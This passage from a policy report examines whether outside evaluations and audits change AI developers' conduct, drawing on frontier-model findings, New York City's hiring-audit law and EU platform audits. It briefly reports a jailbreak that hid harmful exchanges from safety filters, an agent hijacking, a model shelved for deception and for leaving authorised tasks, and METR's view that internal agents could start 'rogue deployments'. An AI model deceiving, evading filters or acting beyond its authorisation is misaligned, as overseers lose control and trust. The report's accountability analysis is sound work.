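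California's SB 813 would have the state write standards for verification bodies, and those standards could include minimum procedures of this kind. A legislature could set the limit on acceptable risk in law and let a technical body update the tests that provide evidence of whether a model stays within it.

The tests need regular replacement. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is reasonable for rules about conflicts of interest but far too slow for a cybersecurity benchmark. More frequent revision would keep a standard current, but two certificates from the same year might then be based on different requirements, so each would have to list the edition of the standard used.

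PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. A standard could specify this kind of procedure and let the questions change. It could also remove a benchmark from its approved list after a year unless evaluators showed that it still distinguished stronger models from weaker ones.

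## Have outside evaluations and audits changed what developers do?

Illinois's mandatory audits of frontier developers don't start until 2028, so the direct evidence is about outside evaluations. The main source is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

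The researchers narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a public statement in which the company described a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a model change, new safeguard or access restriction, and attributed it to the finding. They found no such statement for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%.

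Governments rarely acted on the findings either. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211, but only one case involved binding action.

The definition of a response is strict, so a company that fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator counts as not having responded. Companies have reason to keep quiet about repairs, since describing one can show attackers where to look. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The 14% could also be too high, because a company might credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, or announce a safeguard that doesn't work.

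The sample also excludes unpublished findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an evaluator's agreement can let the developer block publication of adverse findings. Companies may have ignored some of the unpublished findings and fixed the flaws described in others before release. The 86% is therefore strong evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm a repair, but weak evidence about how often companies make one.

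### Cases where a result led to a change

Some developers' responses to outside testing are well documented. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could, about half the time, take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. That year British and American government testers built a jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's filters. Anthropic reported restructuring its safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack.

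OpenAI also extended its monitoring of internal AI agents to more of its training and testing around the time METR reviewed the monitoring system. METR published its review in October 2026. Outsiders can't tell what the company would have done without the evaluators in any of these cases, though OpenAI could hardly have fixed two flaws it didn't know about.

A test result can also stop a release, even close to launch. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal had reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standards and made the decision, so the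 case doesn't show whether outside audits work.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that the developers had run 68% of them themselves.

Developers have given outside evaluators better access, which is different from fixing the problems evaluators find. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI allowed more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" but could not have made them highly robust.

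The image-recognition case that Mökander and colleagues cited comes closer to showing cause and effect. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the three companies from the first audit for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), error rates in identifying the gender of darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 23%. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had measured those two earlier, but it suggests that companies respond when an outsider names them, publishes a simple measure of their performance, and can easily repeat the test.

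### New York City's hiring law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked how 391 employers had responded to New York City's bias-audit law, which took effect in July 2023. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and the required notices to job applicants from 13 (about 3%).

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does. An employer that posted nothing might have ignored the law, concluded that its software was exempt, or not used any. Neither the investigators nor job applicants could tell which.

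DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review by the New York State Comptroller that called the first two years of the law's enforcement "ineffective". The reviewers made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring software never reached the city agency responsible for the law. The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's reviewers found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

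Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement. They report that the agency accepted ten of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The agency declined to investigate all of the potential violations the state had found, or to look for violations before receiving complaints.

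The counts show that few audits became public and that officials checked them poorly, but not whether any employer changed or abandoned its software because of an audit.

### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced more detailed results. Its yearly audits cover services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and these services pay their own auditors. The auditor rates a company's compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google's published response to its own audit (Google, 2025).

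In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion, according to *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) by KPMG, which is one of the auditors. Stripchat's opinion was positive, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the European Commission had so many investigations open.

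The opinions on individual obligations were much more favourable, because a few failures were usually enough to make the overall opinion negative:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All obligations | 79% | 15% | 6% | Not counted |
| Assess risks to society | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Tell people promptly what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

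The share of negative opinions across all obligations had fallen from 11% in the first round. For the duty to keep a public database of advertisements, it fell from about 63% to 19%. Some of this decline probably reflects real repairs, but the second round included four additional services, and the Commission was investigating and fining platforms at the same time. For the duty to tell people what had happened to reported content, the share rose from 15% to 43%. KPMG found little evidence that platforms' short-term repairs to content moderation would last.

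#### Where auditors declined to conclude

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 first-round reports for their opinions on platforms' duties concerning risks to society. Auditors gave no opinion on these duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which the Commission was investigating. An industry group that includes several large audit firms had advised its members to give no opinion in many such cases, because the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them.

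FTI Consulting, which audited X, ignored that advice and was the only first-round auditor to give negative opinions on these duties. X refused to carry out its recommendations and then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions on matters under investigation. KPMG's second-round figures show no negative opinions for X on any individual obligation, though BDO's overall opinion was negative because of the investigations. Someone who compared only the two sets of opinions could mistake the change of auditor for an improvement by X.

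Albert found that when auditors did reach conclusions about risk, they mostly checked procedures. At least three recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not decide whether a particular feature should have had one. The law set no benchmark for that decision.

Better criteria seem to have had some effect. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat's assessment now also covers access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. But Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, its auditor, rejected that argument and rated the company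 non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

### Which lessons apply to language models?

Identifying who is covered, which is difficult in New York, should be much easier in Illinois, where so few developers are likely to qualify that officials could quickly check them all.

The lack of benchmarks is a closer parallel. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some first-round reports disclosed benchmarks that the platforms had defined. Illinois auditors will likewise judge developers against the developers' own frameworks. If a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor will be tempted to confirm only that a safeguards document exists. An auditor could also face a conflict with a regulator if the attorney general were already investigating the developer. In that case, reporting what its own evidence shows and what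 evidence it has not seen would be more useful than giving no opinion.

Even if DSA audits have led platforms to repair their notices and databases, that is little evidence that an audit would reduce a rare and severe risk from language models. A platform makes millions of moderation decisions, so an auditor can sample them and count how many users received a notice. There is no comparable sample of catastrophes caused by language models, so an auditor has to rely on tests, elicitation and judgement.

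The DSA will soon apply directly to one language model product, ChatGPT. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026, that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine and must comply with the additional duties by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These duties include independent audits of its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. It is unclear whether the duties also cover the ordinary chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, an audit could cover how ChatGPT chooses its news sources but not a conversation about suicide in which it never searched the web.

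### Do weak audits lend false credibility?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because a company that passes one can show the report to customers and officials, who may then stop asking questions. This is part of the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern about badly designed assessment schemes, and conflicts of interest add to the danger.

New York's experience supports this criticism. The state's reviewers had concerns about the auditors' independence and methods, although the city agency had found almost nothing wrong and a job applicant who read one of the 32 companies' audits would have had little reason to doubt it. Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who collected 44 audit reports published under the law, note that even some of the auditors say these audits are not holistic evaluations of hiring software.

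In the DSA audits, auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative opinion, so it is hard to accuse them of flattering the industry. But a positive opinion on risk can easily mislead readers into thinking that users are safe, when the auditor mainly checked that the platform had documented a process. Scott and Jahangir point out that the reports don't address whether companies keep users safe. Auditors of language models could create the same false impression by approving a developer's release procedure without examining the tests behind it.

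None of this evidence measures whether weak audits make people trust a company more. The charge that they do is plausible, but measuring the harm would take an experiment or a survey of buyers and officials.

Defenders reply that even limited audits create records and duties. When a DSA audit opinion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements and the platform must publish a response. X therefore had to explain publicly why it rejected FTI's recommendations. FTI also recorded that X claimed to have assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment, which outsiders might never have learned without an audit.

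Defenders of audits are right that the records are useful, provided that someone competent reads them. The state's reviewers found 17 potential problems because the companies had published their audits, but the city missed nearly all of them in the same documents. Vague reports are less useful. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined 19 audit reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and found significant problems with how auditors verified platforms' transparency practices.

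The argument about duties is weaker, because a company can fulfill a duty to respond without repairing anything. X did so by responding that it would not make the repairs. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stronger duty, under which AI companies would document and justify their corrective actions. The verifier would then retest the system, check that the repairs had not caused related failures, and publish a statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations. A future version of the Belfer study could then count repairs that outsiders had tested, instead of relying on what companies chose to announce.
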